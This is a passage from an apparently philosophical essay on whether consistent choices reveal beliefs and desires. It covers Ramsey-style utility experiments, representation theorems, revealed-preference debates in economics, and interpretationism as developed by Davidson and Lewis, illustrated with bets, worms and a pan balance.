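In 1954 the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel tried out Ramsey's method at Stanford with small amounts of real money. They published the results in *Decision Making* (1957). Davidson later drew on Ramsey's method in his account of how we interpret other people.

An earlier experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had shown why the method was needed. Over about four months, nine Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard accepted or refused bets that would either lose them five cents or win them a larger sum. The players knew the odds, but none of them always took the option with the better average payoff. Mosteller and Nogee inferred that the players' utilities were not proportional to money. But players whose utilities were proportional to money could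 have made the same choices if their credences differed from the stated odds.

In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955) criticised the earlier design for assuming that credences match the odds. They also objected that nearly every choice was between gambling and not gambling, so how much a player liked taking part could distort the results. They mostly offered choices between two gambles instead. To find an event to which a person gave a credence of one half, they looked for one where the person didn't care which outcome won the bet and which lost it. For example, heads qualifies if someone is indifferent between a bet that wins 13 cents on heads and loses 7 on tails, and one that wins 13 cents on tails and loses 7 on heads.

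They then gave losing 4 cents a utility of −1 and winning 6 cents a utility of +1, and looked for the amounts of money with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. A loss has a utility of −3, for example, if a person finds a 50-50 gamble between that loss and winning 6 cents exactly as bad as losing 4 cents for certain. For someone whose utility rises in proportion to money, that loss is 14 cents.

The hypothesis required thirteen indifferences between gambles on these six amounts. Four of them are enough to find the missing amounts, and the other nine are predictions. For instance, an even chance of losing 4 cents or receiving the amount with utility 3 should be exactly as good as winning 6 cents, because the utilities −1 and 3 average 1. Mosteller and Nogee had assigned utilities without systematically checking predictions of this kind, so their numbers might not have reflected differences in how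 much the players valued the sums.

Davidson and colleagues concluded that experimenters can measure utility in this way for some individuals in appropriate circumstances. They considered their results on credence more tentative. Their axioms required a person's credences in an event and in its opposite to add up to 1, but did not require her credence in "rain or snow" to equal her credence in rain plus her credence in snow. They left that condition out because earlier evidence suggested that people often violate it. As a result, the method did not quite measure probabilities, even when it worked.

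Real people are also rarely exactly indifferent, so the experimenters had to allow for approximate answers. *A non-linear model for the experimental measurement of utility* describes a drawback of one of their models, which permitted a person to choose an option that was never better than another and sometimes worse.

The experiment tested each person briefly, on very few options. It could have shown that someone's choices did not fit expected utility, so a success was informative about those choices. But the balance with eight hooks would also have passed the test, and the experimenters claimed only that a person chooses "as if" trying to maximise expected utility. They did not try to explain how people came to choose that way.

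### Different credences behind the same choices

Freya's credence of 0.25 depends on the untested assumption that the weather doesn't change how much she values the prizes. Suppose she thinks rain as likely as not, but everything pleases her less on wet days, so each prize has half its usual utility in the rain and one and a half times its usual utility in the dry. "Ticket if rain, pencil if dry" is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.25. The cake, which she gets in either case, is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 in the rain plus 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.25 in the dry, which also comes to 0.25, so she is still indifferent between the two options.

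Both descriptions give every gamble on the weather the same expected utility. A prize on a wet day contributes 0.25 times its original utility in the first description and 0.5 × 0.5 times that utility in the second, which is the same amount. For a prize on a dry day, the multipliers are 0.75 and 0.5 × 1.5, which are also equal. Utilities can be rescaled in this way to fit any credence strictly between 0 and 1. To give Freya a credence of 0.9 in rain, we multiply her original utilities by about 0.28 for wet days and by 7.5 for dry ones.

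We can do the same thing to the balance. If we move every hook to 2 cm from the pivot, halve each weight on the rain hooks, and increase each weight on the dry hooks by half, the beam tips exactly as before, because turning force depends only on weight multiplied by distance.

Savage's axioms don't exclude the second description. They require Freya to rank the prizes in the same order whatever the weather, and she does. His theorem yields a unique credence only because it leaves out descriptions in which the strength of a desire varies with the state. Meacham and Weisberg (2010) point out in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the standard theorems therefore can't correctly represent agents whose utilities vary in this way, arguably including people.

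Including the weather in the prize, so that a ticket on a wet day and a ticket on a dry day are different consequences, avoids this problem but conflicts with Savage's assumption that every way of matching consequences to states is a possible act. One of these acts would give Freya a ticket on a dry day if it rains, which is impossible. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, observes that the assumption is more plausible the more coarsely we describe the consequences. But with coarse descriptions, the value of a consequence can vary with the weather, which was the original problem.

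Ramsey tried to avoid this by treating his basic prizes as complete courses of the world, including the weather. He had to assume that there are wet worlds and dry worlds of every value, which Bradley considers inconsistent with the rest of his framework. Bradley proposes instead that however bad a possibility is on average, some further circumstances would make it exactly as good as any other. For example, some wet day is just as good for Freya as a given dry one. That seems plausible, but she can't choose the weather, so her choices between prizes won't reveal which wet day that is.

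The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a theory that does not separate acts, states and consequences. Agents rank propositions by how much they would welcome learning that each was true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is if the proposition is true. Even a ranking of every proposition is compatible with many probability functions.

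Take a gardener who wants rain. Give her a credence of 0.25 in rain, which has a value of 3 for her, and a credence of 0.75 in dry weather, which has a value of −1. The average is 0. The same ranking fits a credence of 0.5 in each, with values of 2 and −2. Schwarz, in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*, gives the general rule. If *C(X)* is the credence in a proposition and *V(X)* its value, on a scale that gives 0 to what is certain anyway, then a new pair fits equally well for a range of numbers *k*:

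*C′(X)* = *C(X)*(1 + *kV(X)*)

*V′(X)* = *V(X)*(1 + *k*) / (1 + *kV(X)*)

For the gardener, *k* is 1/3. A positive *k* raises the agent's credence in what it wants and lowers the value of those things to compensate, so we can't tell from the ranking whether the agent is a wishful thinker or has stronger desires and less optimistic expectations. *k* has to be 0 only if the agent's values have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

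David Lewis argued that another kind of gap remains even if we also know everything the agent has perceived and how it would have acted on other evidence. Elliott gives a numerical example with three possibilities that are alike in everything the agent could do or observe. The agent's credences in them are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their utilities are 3, 6 and 9. If the credences are changed to 0.3, 0.3 and 0, and the utilities to 7, 7 and 5, the credences still add up to 0.6, and the credence-weighted average utility of the three is still 7. No choice or observation can distinguish the two descriptions, although the agent finds the third possibility the most likely in one and rules it out in the other. Schwarz applies the same technique to emeralds that nobody has ever seen. An agent's choices may fit equally well with being certain that they are green or being certain that they are blue.

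Elliott also doubts that choices can supply the complete ranking that the theorems start from. To learn how someone ranks the 83rd and 84th of a hundred available acts, we must ask what she would do if those two were her only options. But finding her options so reduced would surprise her and change her beliefs, perhaps drastically, and her choice would reflect the new beliefs. If her beliefs didn't change, it would be hard to explain why she acted differently. The objection is weaker in a laboratory, where people expect an experimenter to offer only two gambles, but an experimenter can't derive all of a person's beliefs and desires from such offers.

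### Different rules for turning beliefs into choices

Every description so far has assumed that the agent maximises expected utility. If we drop that assumption, more descriptions fit the same preferences. Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy the usual axioms can also be described as having degrees of belief that don't obey the laws of probability.

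In Zynda's example, degrees of belief run from 1 to 10. We multiply each ordinary credence by 9 and add 1, so Freya believes in rain to degree 3.25 and in dry weather to degree 7.75. To choose, she multiplies the utility of the prize in each kind of weather by her degree of belief in that weather, adds the results, and subtracts both utilities. "Ticket if rain, pencil if dry" scores 3.25 − 1 = 2.25. The cake scores 3.25 × 0.25 + 7.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25, which is also 2.25. Every gamble's score is nine times its ordinary expected utility, so she makes the same choices as before.

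Measuring degrees of belief from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1 may be like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit. According to *Realism and representations in decision theory*, anyone who thinks credences are real has to explain when two descriptions attribute different states of mind and when they differ only in notation. The scale from 1 to 10 preserves the relative sizes of all the gaps between degrees of belief. Meacham and Weisberg use a rescaling that doesn't, which turns a credence *p* into 1/(1 − *p*) − 2. On this scale, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 become about −0.67, 0 and 2, so the second gap is now three times as large as the first. If it means anything to say that Freya is much more confident of one thing than of another, the two scales give conflicting descriptions of her.

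The next alternative differs in more than notation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann divide an agent into a *reward function*, which scores what happens, and a *planner*, which turns the reward function into a *policy*, a rule for what to do in every situation. They prove that no one can work out from a policy alone which planner and reward function produced it. For example, a rational planner that always picks the highest expected reward will choose the ticket if it has Freya's utilities. An anti-rational planner that always picks the lowest will also choose the ticket if the signs of those utilities are reversed. The ticket is then worth −1 and the pencil 0, so the anti-rational planner picks the ticket because it is worse.

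The two planners follow the same policy, so watching Freya for longer, or in more situations, won't distinguish them. Asking her won't help either, if her answers count as part of the policy. In one description she gets what she wants, and in the other she wants pencils and always acts against that desire. A third description gives her no desires. It assigns a reward of 0 to everything, and its planner ignores rewards and contains a list of what she does.

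### Being representable and having beliefs

Even if only one description fits an agent, that description could be false. Meacham and Weisberg remark that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but isn't one. A representation theorem shows that an agent's preferences match those of some possible maximiser of expected utility, but it doesn't show that the agent is that maximiser.

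Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, whom they imagine as a perfect maximiser of expected utility. A blow to the head gives him the degrees of belief and desire of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe, and acts on it. His preferences still satisfy the axioms, so the theorem assigns him the degrees of belief and desire he had before the blow, which he no longer has.

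One could object that such a Holmes is impossible, because nobody could have Moriarty's beliefs and desires while consistently acting on Holmes's preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this objection adds a claim, not contained in the theorem, about how beliefs and desires are connected to preferences. An interpretationist will accept that claim, but must defend it on grounds other than the theorem.

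Meacham and Weisberg argue that no such addition will work. If the addition is a factual claim that people's real credences and utilities are the ones in the theorem, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not on a $2,295 computer. We could protect the theory by supposing that they get a special thrill from large percentage discounts. But if we count every impulse and habit as part of what someone wants, "utility" comes to mean whatever in her preferences her beliefs don't explain. Saying that the theory is approximately true doesn't help either, because rival theories predict human choices more accurately.

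A more cautious claim is that if someone's preferences met the axioms, the theorem would describe her mind correctly. Nobody has evidence for or against this, because we have never met such a person. She might have vague beliefs with no numbers attached, or follow some other rule that happens to produce the same choices.

The remaining option is to define "credence" as whatever number the theorem assigns. That makes the claim true, but people who violate the axioms then have no credences in this sense, and we would still need a reason to think that credences defined this way have anything to do with belief.

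Most of this evidence concerns human beings, and it doesn't show that an unfamiliar agent that did satisfy the axioms would lack the credences assigned to it. But the argument undermines the inference from satisfying the axioms to having beliefs. The balance with eight hooks also counts against that inference, because it satisfies the relevant axioms but has never detected rain.

### Ways of narrowing the choice

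When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An observer could do the same here by assuming that Freya's utilities stay constant, which is simpler than giving them a separate multiplier for each kind of weather. This assumption would sometimes be wrong, since many people do enjoy things less in the rain, but it would be a reasonable place to start without other information.

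Simplicity does much less to rule out the anti-rational description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Two minus signs turn a rational planner with a reward function into an anti-rational planner with the negative of that function, and they add almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that an accurate account of a human being, including her biases, would be more complex than an absurd one on which she is perfectly rational and wants only to do what she does. If so, simplicity would favour the absurd account. The simplest description of the balance refers to distances and weights, but not to beliefs or desires.

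An observer can also consider what the agent perceives, but this may not settle which credences the agent has. Suppose Freya sees dark clouds and now values "ticket if rain, pencil if dry" as highly as the paperback. If her utilities are constant, her credence in rain has risen from 0.25 to 0.5. If they vary with the weather as before, it has risen from 0.5 to 0.75. The odds she gives to rain have tripled in both cases, so the observer still can't tell how confident she was before she saw the clouds.

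Freya's response to the clouds is still informative, because something in her responds to signs of rain and changes how she bets, while the balance has the same "credence" in rain whatever the sky looks like. The observer can also assume that she responds reasonably to what she has seen. If the only forecast she has read gave a 25% chance of rain, a credence of 0.25 makes more sense than one of 0.5. Lewis proposed choosing between descriptions in roughly this way, by attributing the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the agent's life. But this method assumes that the agent forms beliefs from evidence, so it can settle how confident Freya is but not whether the balance is confident of anything.

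We could also count as real only what all the descriptions that fit Freya's choices have in common, as we do with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Meacham and Weisberg attribute a view like this to Zynda, on which Freya's beliefs only rank possibilities by how likely they are. She thinks dry weather is more likely than rain, but there is no fact about how much more likely.

Meacham and Weisberg object that this leaves out too much. We could no longer explain why one person asserts something and another doesn't by saying that the first is more confident of it. We also could not explain why someone would immediately choose to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on a politician being an alien, but would hesitate over which of two politicians was more likely to be an alien. The size of the difference in confidence seems to matter in both cases.

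Freya's choices settle even the order of her beliefs and desires only if we restrict which descriptions of her count. The order is the same on Zynda's scale of 1 to 10 as on the usual one. But if her utilities may vary with the weather, her choices also fit a credence of 0.9 in rain, so they don't settle whether she thinks dry weather is more likely. If we also allow anti-rational planners, her choices don't settle whether she wants the ticket more than the pencil. With no restrictions, the descriptions that fit have only her choices in common, so the observer needs a reason from outside those choices to rule any of them out.

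## Deciding what "preference" refers to when a test is passed

Economists devised the tests that the worms passed, and many did so to avoid making claims about minds. An economist who reports that worms prefer one food to another may mean only that they eat more of it at certain densities. A reader who thinks she is describing what worms want will draw conclusions that her results don't support. Anyone judging whether the worms have minds therefore needs to know what "preference" refers to in the result, and economists and philosophers have disagreed about this since the 1930s.

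### Samuelson's attempt to do without utility

In the late nineteenth century, economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Francis Edgeworth thought of utility as an amount of pleasure. Edgeworth wanted an instrument to measure it, which he called a hedonimeter. None existed, and by the early twentieth century introspection no longer counted as scientific observation. *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory* (Hands, 2007) recounts how economists responded by following Vilfredo Pareto and assuming only that a shopper ranks bundles of goods. Any numbers that preserved the ranking could then serve as utilities.

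Paul Samuelson thought this did not go far enough. In 1938 he complained that even the latest theory showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed starting from purchases instead. He required purchases to satisfy a version of the Weak Axiom, the one Dora breaks with her apples and oranges. This condition is about prices, money and goods, not anything in the shopper's head, and Samuelson derived much of the existing theory of demand from it.

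In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to chains of purchases and derived the rest. Beck (2024) explains in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that for any shopper who meets the extended condition, some utility function has the same implications for demand. The theory without utility was therefore equivalent to the theory with it. Samuelson had set out to remove utility from economics, but the research he started produced tools for estimating it, such as Afriat's method.

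### What counts as evidence, and what a preference is

The most uncompromising modern statement is *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), by the Princeton economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. They were answering neuroeconomists, who use data about the brain to criticise economic models. Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) quotes their main argument. If a brain scan leads someone to propose a new theory of choice, and the theory predicts different choices from the old one, economists can test it by observing choices. If it predicts the same choices, the change adds nothing, because "the testable implications of a theory are its content". Economists have no further use for the scan in either case, although Gul and Pesendorfer welcome psychology as a source of ideas.

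Their position combines two theses. The first is that economists should test their theories only on people's choices. The second is that to say someone prefers tea to coffee is just to describe a pattern in what she chooses or would choose. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that an economist can accept the first thesis, which is about evidence, and reject the second, which is about what preferences are. Archaeologists rely mostly on pots, pans and other remains, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, an economist could look only at receipts and still think that they are evidence of something in the shopper, her ranking of fruit. The phrase "revealed preference" suggests this, since behaviour that reveals a preference presumably reveals something other than itself.

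The thesis about evidence is also doubtful in its own right. Noahpinion gives an example from finance. Returns on shares are slightly predictable over the long run, and economists disagree about why. Investors' tolerance for risk may vary over time, or their expectations may be irrational. A share's price depends on both, so prices alone can't separate them, just as Freya's bets couldn't separate her credence in rain from how much she enjoys things on wet days. A survey of investors' expectations might separate them. If the survey also helped to predict prices, Gul and Pesendorfer could test that prediction on prices, but making it would require the survey. *How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further, arguing that standard economics already has content that no general procedure for observing choices could reveal.

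If economists use "preference" only for patterns of choice, neuroscientists can't refute them by failing to find a utility function in the brain. Econlib (2006) criticizes the essay but accepts the general point that two fields can't contradict each other if they are about different things.

But if facts about minds can't count against a claim about preferences, the claim can't by itself be evidence of a mind. On this reading, "the worms prefer a mixture of the two foods" is true, and so is "the balance prefers heavier weights". A firm whose departments order separately also has preferences, as long as its total purchases satisfy GARP. We can still use these claims to predict what the worms will eat at other densities or what the firm will buy at other prices, but we can't learn from them whether the worms or the firm want anything.

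### Romeo's poison

The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that economists can't mean choice by "preference", even though some of them say they do. Romeo drinks poison in the tomb, although Juliet is only asleep and he could have lived with her. An observer who equates preference with choice has to conclude that he preferred dying to living with Juliet. In fact he preferred to live with her, but he believed she was dead. An observer can infer his preference from his choice only if they know what he believed.

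The same mistake can lead to wrong predictions. Beck borrows a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will probably be wrong about what she does next.

Theories of shopping usually avoid the problem by assuming that shoppers know what they are buying. We need a similar assumption to read the worm experiment as showing what worms prefer in Hausman's sense. To infer that a worm wanted the mixture it ate, we have to assume that it had roughly accurate beliefs about the streams. This presupposes that worms can have beliefs, which is half of what the judge was trying to find out.

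Hausman defines a preference as a total subjective comparative evaluation. The agent ranks the options in light of everything it considers relevant, and this ranking, together with its beliefs, causes its choices. People can have such preferences about things they don't choose. A voter can prefer one candidate to another even though her vote doesn't decide the election. In a game, a player's best opening move may depend on how she ranks outcomes that only her opponent can choose between. If preferences were choices, she would have no preference between those outcomes, and game theorists could not describe the game.

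If Hausman is right, consistent choices are fallible evidence of a preference, as a cough is of a cold. A misinformed agent can fail to choose what it prefers, and something other than a preference can produce consistent choices.

### Preferences and electrons

Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody sees directly, because their best theory of the droplet trails that electrons leave in cloud chambers could not be true without them. Dietrich and List think that we should believe in preferences for the same kind of reason. They argue that our best theories of economic decisions could not be true unless something played the roles of preferences and beliefs. In any normal science, we provisionally accept the existence of whatever our best theories require, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Economics is a normal science, so economists should provisionally accept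 that people have preferences and beliefs.

A critic could agree that something real corresponds to the utility function but deny that it is mental. Dietrich and List reply that a state is mental partly because of the role it plays. Beliefs represent the world to an agent, and preferences motivate the agent to act. They claim only that playing such a role indicates a mental state, not that it is all there is to being one.

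They concede that in the simplest case the dispute makes little practical difference. If an agent chooses consistently from every menu and nothing is uncertain, exactly one ranking fits its choices, and we could restate any claim about the ranking as a claim about the choices. The dispute matters when several explanations fit the same choices. In an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony expects nobody else to give and is sorry that there will be no fair, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. Tony's regret suggests that he would contribute if he expected his neighbours to, whereas Vince's hatred of fairs suggests that he still would not. The regret is clearly relevant if preferences cause choices, but if the two men's preferences were just their refusals to give, it would be unclear why the regret should help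 us predict anything.

This argument is persuasive for people but much weaker for the worm, because it depends on which theory of the agent is best. A GARP test shows that a utility function fits the worm's choices, but not that utility theory explains them better than rival theories do. The account based on head bends explains the same choices without any ranking of mixtures. If that account is the better theory, the reasoning that supports believing in electrons gives us no reason to believe in the worm's preferences. For the pan balance, mechanics is clearly the better theory. A firm is a harder case, because the theory that it pursues profits may compete with one about the routines its departments follow.

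Something can also play the formal role of a preference without playing the mental one. In an economic model, a utility function plays the role of a preference, and weight in grams can play the same role for the balance. But a preference in Dietrich and List's sense also has to motivate an agent, and weight doesn't motivate the balance. With humans, we already know there is an agent to motivate.

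### Defences of revealed preference

Several philosophers have recently defended the view that preferences in economics are patterns of choice, or something close to it. Christopher Clarke (2016) treats "preference" as a technical term. When an economist says that someone prefers X to Y, she means that the person would choose X in certain circumstances where Y is available. She can depart from everyday usage, as physicists do when they say that someone holding a heavy box still is doing no work on it. Beck rejects the view but agrees that it is coherent. An economist can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine, meaning something about her mind, and use the word differently in her next paper. On Clarke's reading, a worm or firm that passes the test has preferences in the technical sense, but whether it has them in the everyday sense is a separate question.

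Romeo is still a problem for this reading, because the relevant circumstances seem to include what he believes. Thoma accepts this. In her version, economists should describe the options to fit the agent's beliefs, and should mention a feature only if believing it to be present or absent would change what the agent chooses. Described this way, Romeo chose death over a life without Juliet. Preferences are still just actual or hypothetical choices, and economists need not say what motivates them. Beck objects that the features that would change someone's choice are just those her preferences respond to, so Thoma still relies on information about motivation. Even if Thoma can answer this, her account can't help a judge discover a mind, because we would have to know whether the worm has any beliefs about its options before we could describe them in her way.

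Thoma also argues that what economists call preferences are too detailed to be attitudes that people have. She imagines someone who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To fit both choices to a single ranking, we have to distinguish coffee on a day with a meeting from coffee on a day without one. People seldom form such detailed attitudes before choosing a drink. Beck replies that the preference could be the whole mechanism behind both choices, whether or not she is conscious of all of it. Claims about this mechanism go beyond her observed choices. If we had watched her only on days without meetings, "she always chooses coffee" would correctly summarize what we saw but misdescribe the mechanism, which also leads her to choose tea when she has an important meeting.

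Beck's reply treats preferences as real causes, but it may attribute them to too many things. If a preference is whatever mechanism produces the right set of choices, the circuit that controls a worm's head bends could be one, and so could the beam and pivot of a balance. Beck also expects preferences to work together with beliefs, which would exclude the balance. But then showing that something has a preference requires evidence that it has beliefs, and a GARP test provides none.

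Another objection to the choice reading is that it makes explanations circular. If preferring tea is the same thing as choosing it, Anna can't choose tea *because* she prefers it. Kate Vredenburgh (2020) replies using a theory on which one thing causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second. Beck applies this theory to two choices that expected utility theory connects. Suppose Anna chooses tea over coffee, and also prefers a coin toss that could win her tea to one that could win her coffee. If her preference for tea is just her choice of tea, it explains her choice of gamble only if changing only what she drinks would change how she gambles. But if we forced her hand towards the coffee, she would presumably still gamble on tea. To change both choices, we would have to change whatever produces them, which is what mentalists call her preference.

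Vredenburgh's idea works better if a preference is a set of facts about which circumstances lead to which choices, because changing the circumstances then changes the choice. The worms, for example, choose differently when the density of their food changes. But the density explains this difference, and someone can accept the explanation without thinking that worms have desires. Beck points out that in the human case, the circumstances must often include what people expect, so the explanation becomes psychological again.

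Guala (2019) takes a position between the two sides. He takes preferences to be dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs, but he doesn't require them to have the same basis in every agent, so committees, animals and robots can have them too. Hausman has accepted that this account is more general than his own, which covers only people. On Guala's account, a judge would need to know whether an agent's choices change when its information changes but its options stay the same. For example, a firm that orders a machine because of a mistaken sales forecast may cancel the order when the forecast is corrected. The case of the worms is less clear because, although training changed their choices, we can't tell from those choices whether it changed what they expected from each food, how much they wanted it, or only how they steered.

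Ross (2025), in *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, defends the methods of mainstream microeconomics while still treating preferences as real. He argues that the best defence appeals to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Hausman and his opponents disagree about whether a preference is a state that causes behaviour or just a description of it. A follower of Dennett can say that an agent really has preferences when its behaviour has the right pattern, even if no separate inner state matches each one. If so, a worm or a firm that passes the test might have preferences in the sense that matters to the judge. But this would depend on whether the GARP pattern is rich enough, and on whether Dennett is right about minds.

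### When the word changes its meaning

An argument can look valid because "preference" means one thing in one premise and something else in another. Here is an example:

1. The worms' choices satisfy GARP.
2. Anything whose choices satisfy GARP has preferences.
3. Anything that has preferences wants some things more than others.
4. So the worms want some things more than others.

Whether "preference" means a pattern of choice or a mental ranking, at least one of the premises is false. If preferences are patterns of choice, anything that satisfies GARP has them, but it need not want anything. The machine that spends half its money on each fruit satisfies GARP and wants nothing. If preferences are mental rankings, anything that has them wants some things more than others, but something can satisfy GARP without having them, as the same machine does.

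A more cautious person could claim only that satisfying GARP makes it more likely that an agent mentally ranks its options. This argument can use "preference" in one sense throughout, but it is weak in the worms' case, because even an agent choosing at random would usually satisfy GARP on the worms' seven budgets.

Gul and Pesendorfer's thesis that preferences are only patterns of choice is a decision about how economists should use a word. It isn't evidence for or against desires in firms, worms or people, so it can't show that a firm doesn't really want anything. As Dietrich and List observe, even the thesis's strictest defenders presumably think that their friends have mental states.

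The meaning of "preference" can also change when people move from preferences to welfare. It seems plausible that getting what you prefer is usually good for you, at least if you want it. Economists often judge institutions by how well they satisfy the preferences people reveal in their choices, and Gul and Pesendorfer defend this practice. But if a preference is only a pattern of choice, we stop a balance from getting what it prefers whenever we hold it level, and nobody thinks this harms the balance. To claim that a worm is worse off without its preferred food, we need evidence that the food matters to the worm, for example that it is good for the worm or that the worm wants it.

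Replacing "prefers" with "chooses" may not remove the ambiguity. In everyday life and in much of psychology, choosing is something a person does, often after considering the options. Economists can use the word for any systematic response to incentives, often measured across a whole population. In that sense, Becker's households choose to buy fewer apples when the price goes up, even if each household picks at random. It is safer to report what the experimenters measured: the worms' average share of pumps in the better food rose with its relative density. Concluding from this that worms have desires requires a further premise about what it is to have a desire.

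## Deciding whether fitting a rational pattern is enough

Interpretationists hold that for an agent to have beliefs and desires is for it to be best interpreted as having them, chiefly because this makes sense of its behaviour as rational. That could connect consistent choices to a mind, since on this view having a mind consists in fitting a rational pattern, and nothing more is needed behind the pattern. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett each developed a version of this idea, although Lewis fits the label least well.

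### Preference and length

Suppose we lay three steel rods side by side, two at a time. Rod A sticks out beyond B, B beyond C, and C beyond A. We can't assign lengths that fit these results, because A would have to be longer than itself. We would suspect that one rod had expanded between comparisons, that we had misread a comparison, or that sticking out didn't indicate greater length in this case. We would not conclude that each rod was longer than the next, because it would then be unclear what "longer" meant.

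Davidson, in *Mental Events* (1970), made the same claim about preference. We rely on a whole theory of length, including transitivity, when we assign lengths, and on a whole theory of a person's beliefs, desires and decisions when we attribute an attitude to her. If she seems to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water, and water to tea, we look for an explanation, such as a change of mind, a misunderstanding, or a difference between the options that we had overlooked. Piper objected that such explanations make the axioms impossible to violate. For Davidson, they are a normal part of finding out what someone prefers, which we can do only by assuming that most of her preferences fit together. If everything a creature did was disordered, we would run out of explanations and have to conclude that it had no preferences, rather than irrational ones.

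The comparison supports the claim that having preferences requires some consistency, but not that consistency is enough. "Heavier than" and "older than" are as transitive as "longer than", so we can't conclude from transitivity alone that a ranking of the rods ranks them by length. We also have to know how we compared them. Likewise, a transitive ranking inferred from choices might reflect an agent's preferences, the weights of the objects, or the order of a doctor's list.

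Even the claim that fitting a rational pattern is necessary needs some care. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. The person who always takes the lottery that is likely to pay more may have rational intransitive preferences. Her choices still make sense because we credit her with an aim and accurate beliefs about the chances. They therefore fit a rational pattern, even though they don't fit a ranking of the lotteries. Davidson needs to deny preferences only to a creature whose behaviour shows no rational pattern.

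### Davidson's requirement of language

Ramsey's method worked for Freya because she understood the gambles. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that Davidson couldn't start with this method, because an interpreter must already share a language with someone to describe gambles to her. Davidson wanted to discover a person's beliefs, her desires and the meanings of her words together. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), he took decision theory as his model. Just as a person's choices depend on both her beliefs and her desires, whether she accepts a sentence depends on both her beliefs and what the sentence means.

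Davidson's interpreter observes which of two sentences a speaker, whom Hattiangadi and Stefánsson call Karla, would rather have true, without yet knowing what either means. The interpreter first tries to identify a connective meaning "not both", because every other connective of elementary logic can be built from it. Joining a sentence to itself with this connective gives the sentence's denial. On Jeffrey's theory, if Karla would be pleased to learn that a sentence was true, she would be displeased to learn that it was false. So if a connective reliably reverses her attitude when it joins a sentence to itself, it may mean "not both".

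The interpreter then uses Jeffrey's theory to derive credences and utilities for Karla's sentences, and assigns meanings that make most of the sentences she accepts true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find it puzzling how the interpreter could tell, when Karla picks one sentence over another, whether she believes the chosen sentence or only wants it to be true.

A worm can't take part in this procedure, and Davidson also argued that no creature without language has beliefs. As Marcia Cavell summarises his argument in her introduction to his *Problems of Rationality* (2004), many creatures can find their way around and tell one thing from another, but thinking requires the concept of a mistake, which only creatures that communicate with others about a shared world can have.

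Many people will doubt that thinking requires the concept of a mistake. A dog that barks up one tree when the cat has climbed another seems to have made a mistake, and it isn't obvious why the dog must also have the concept of one. If Davidson is right, the worm has no beliefs, however consistently it chooses its food, but then human babies have no beliefs either.

A machine wouldn't satisfy Davidson just by talking fluently, either. Alan Turing proposed that a computer can think if a questioner can't distinguish its answers from a person's. Davidson replied that the answers might show that the computer had mastered the grammar of a language, but not that it meant anything by its words. To know whether it did, the questioner would have to see what in their shared surroundings caused its responses. The computer would also need a history of dealing with objects and with other speakers. By this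 standard, a machine that ranked tea, coffee and water consistently would also need some connection between its word "tea" and tea.

### Lewis and the platitudes of common sense

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move in other circumstances. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine the mental ones, and did not intend this as a practical method.

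Lewis's answer begins with platitudes that everyone accepts, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. He holds that these platitudes define "belief" and "desire", so something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires if and only if it more or less conforms to them. It is then a very well confirmed empirical fact that nearly every human being has such a system. For Lewis, decision theory is an orderly statement of the most important platitudes, "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". This connects the axioms more closely to minds than when an economist uses them only to summarise purchases.

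But the definition also includes much that is not in the axioms. Lewis lists six principles for interpreting Karl, most of which concern language. The *Rationalization Principle* covers his actions. If Karl's arm goes up, we should attribute to him beliefs and desires that make raising it his best option, ideally the one with the highest expected utility. The *Principle of Charity* requires us to attribute to him the beliefs and desires he ought to have, judged by our own standards but allowing for the life he has led. If Karl has seen misleading evidence, we should attribute to him the error we would have made in his place.

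The Rationalization Principle is very easy to satisfy on its own. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott discusses the philosopher Robert Williams's "option-fatalist", an imaginary agent who is always certain that she can do only one thing, which is whatever she then does. Her action always has the highest expected utility because there is nothing to compare it with. We could interpret any person this way, and the pan balance too. We can rule this interpretation out for people, because a normal life history would give them no reason to believe they never had alternatives. That argument doesn't apply to the balance, which has no history of learning from evidence.

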